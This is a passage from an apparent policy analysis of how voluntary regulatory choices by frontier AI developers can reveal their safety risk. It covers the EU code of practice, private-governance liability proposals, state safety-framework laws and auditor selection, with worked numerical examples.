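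This is the best evidence that a voluntary choice can help a regulator decide where to look. It does not show that the facilities that disclosed violations were already safer, because Toffel and Short chose comparison facilities with the same history. Another limitation is that facilities report their own releases. But a regulator deciding where to send inspectors next year cares mainly about how a company will behave, and the choice was informative about that.

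The policy was less useful for discovering serious violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor. Compared with the violations EPA found itself, they more often concerned reporting and less often concerned emissions. A company could disclose a late form without disclosing an illegal discharge. Toffel and Short also cite earlier research showing that facilities were more likely to disclose violations after regulators scrutinized them more closely, so a policy of this kind probably cannot replace inspections.

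An AI regulator could similarly reduce penalties for developers that report their own safety failures. But it would find it harder to consider those reports together with a developer's record, because few developers have a long history of outside inspections. A developer may have no recorded violations simply because nobody has inspected it.

### What frontier developers can choose

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the closest frontier developers have come to an opt-in scheme. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code that summer. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond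 the AI Act.

A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Signing gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply. Those that have not signed must convince the European Commission that they have another adequate way, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the code when setting fines, which can reach 3% of the company's worldwide revenue.

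As a menu, the code has the same weakness as OSHA's program. A developer with something to hide benefits more than a safe one from facing fewer questions from the Commission, and signing itself is not much more burdensome for it. Any difference in burden would have to come later, when the Commission checks whether signers do what they promised.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a larger reward. A developer could opt in to oversight by a government-licensed private body that checks whether it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue the developer for damages. The government would license several of these bodies, which would compete on cost and methods, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. The proposal resembles the version of Fryer's menu in which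 safe firms accept an auditor. An early version of SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would similarly have given developers certified by a private body a defense in some lawsuits over injury and property damage.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed regulatory markets, in which the government would decide what results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. If all the regulators charged similar fees and choosing a strict one brought no extra benefit, both safe and risky developers would pick the most lenient. The choice would reveal something about a developer's risk if strict regulators charged safe developers less, as an insurer might, but they would first need a way to tell which developers were safe.

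Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give developers even less choice. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes binding federal standards for any developer that has started training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Compliance would not protect developers from lawsuits. Government examiners would do all the checking at first. If enough good private verifiers emerged, each developer would eventually choose one for each kind of risk, and the government would assign a second.

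This pairing could show the regulator which developers tend to choose verifiers that miss things, because a marked difference between the two examinations would prompt a review. A free choice of auditor would hide this pattern. ARI would also pay verifiers through a government-run fund, limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer, and restrict moves between verifiers and the companies they examine. These measures should make capture harder.

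The blueprint could also discourage developers from showing what they can do, because the government's standards could rise but never fall. A developer that demonstrated stronger safeguards could prompt tougher requirements in the next round. This looks like the ratchet effect, though probably a milder form than usual, because the new standard would apply to everyone, and a developer that is unusually good at safety might welcome a rule that costs its rivals more.

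### Promises without a menu

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, both require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. According to ARI, three states had laws requiring such frameworks by August 2026. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets developers choose between sets of duties, but each developer decides what its framework promises, and that choice could reveal something about its safety competence if the incentives were right.

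SB 53 encourages developers to promise little. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million, but it gets no legal benefit from promising more than its rivals. Even a developer that could fix serious flaws within a week 95% of the time would be legally safer promising a fix "within a reasonable period." Performance Track had the opposite defect, because members gained recognition for ambitious goals and faced no penalty for missing them. A regulator that wants to learn from developers' promises has to reward ambitious commitments and penalize developers that break them.

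Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. These commitments are voluntary and come from the White House accord of September 2026. Because companies with such different products and approaches all accepted the same terms, their acceptance does not show which of them is safest.

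Their choice of auditors might reveal more. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring. For now, a developer could hire a demanding auditor and show it everything, or hire a friendly one and show it very little. The first choice would hurt a developer with hidden problems far more than one without them. Outsiders could learn from this choice only if each developer disclosed what its auditor was allowed to see and whether the auditor could publish its findings.

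### What the choices so far have revealed

Developers' choices have revealed little about how dangerous their models are. The European safety chapter puts xAI in the same group as Anthropic and Google, and Meta is the only large American developer that did not sign it. Yet Meta signed the White House accord a year later, as did SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The two documents have different terms, so a company could reasonably accept one and reject the other. A refusal may therefore reflect the details of the text, or the company's relations with the government that wrote it, more than the danger of its models.

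Several of these motives have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A developer facing lawsuits over its training data may avoid a copyright chapter because plaintiffs could use a commitment against it in court. A company that sells mainly to European businesses may sign to reassure them. Another may refuse to sign because it expects the US government to side with it against the EU.

Such motives can quickly weaken a signal. Suppose 5% of safe developers and 15% of risky ones refuse to sign a code because of its safety duties. If an observer initially considers a developer equally likely to be safe or risky, a refusal should raise the estimated chance that it is risky to 75%. Now suppose 20% of each type refuse for legal or political reasons, regardless of the safety duties, and the earlier rates apply to the rest. Then 24% of safe developers and 32% of risky ones refuse, and the chance that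 a refuser is risky falls to 57%. The chance that a signer is risky is 47%, close to the initial 50%.

Choices that risk an unwelcome discovery about a company deserve more weight. For example, a developer with a serious hidden problem would have had more reason to decline METR's 2026 pilot. But all four companies in the pilot joined, so joining does not distinguish among them, and another company may be absent because it was busy or because METR did not ask it.

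### Making liability protection sort developers

Ball's proposal could separate safe developers from risky ones, but protection from lawsuits alone is not a good enough reward. If half of the expected harm in Example A comes from customers' misuse, protection is worth $5 million a year to the safe developer and $100 million to the risky one.

Suppose private oversight costs either developer $3 million a year. As in Example B, the overseer has a 60% chance of finding a flaw that the risky developer has hidden, and a 2% chance of raising a false alarm at the safe one. If failing only means losing protection from lawsuits, the safe developer gains an average of $1.9 million a year by joining and the risky one gains $37 million, so both join. The regulator learns nothing from the choice itself, and the risky developer has a 40% chance of keeping its protection.

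A $100 million fine for hiding a serious flaw would keep the risky developer out, but the risk of a false alarm would then make joining slightly unprofitable for the safe developer too. The scheme therefore needs a reward that is worth as much to a safe developer as to a risky one, such as priority in government testing. This could be valuable in the United States, where, according to ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. The table shows the average yearly gain from joining, assuming that faster clearance is worth $10 million a year to any developer that passes.

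| Terms of the scheme | Safe, can pay in full | Risky, can pay in full | Safe, can pay $1 billion | Risky, can pay $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection only | $1.9 million | $37 million | −$2.5 million | $1 million |
| Protection and fine | −$0.1 million | −$23 million | −$4.5 million | −$59 million |
| Protection, fine and faster clearance | $9.7 million | −$19 million | $5.3 million | −$55 million |

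The last two columns show developers that could pay only $1 billion of the $10 billion in damages, so protection is worth less to them. If the scheme offers only protection, the safe developer stays out and the risky one joins, which is the worst possible result. With all three terms, the scheme works whether or not developers can pay in full.

As in Example B, the government would also have to decide in advance how to supervise developers that stay out. If supervision cost more than $19 million a year, the risky developer would join to escape it. Raising the fine to $200 million would prevent this. Even if supervision cost $50 million a year, the risky developer would still lose $29 million by joining, while the safe one would gain about $58 million. But the overseer would need at least a 51% chance of finding a hidden flaw, and nobody has shown that current tests can achieve this for rare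 and catastrophic failures. The supervision should therefore add to minimum duties that bind every developer.

The overseers would need different incentives from those of OSHA's regional offices. The government should assign them to developers, as the reformers in Gujarat did with auditors, or pair each overseer a developer chooses with one the government assigns, as ARI suggests. Nobody should have a target for the number of members. Once an overseer confirms that a developer hid a serious flaw, the law should suspend that developer's protection immediately, without letting officials wait for the next scheduled review.
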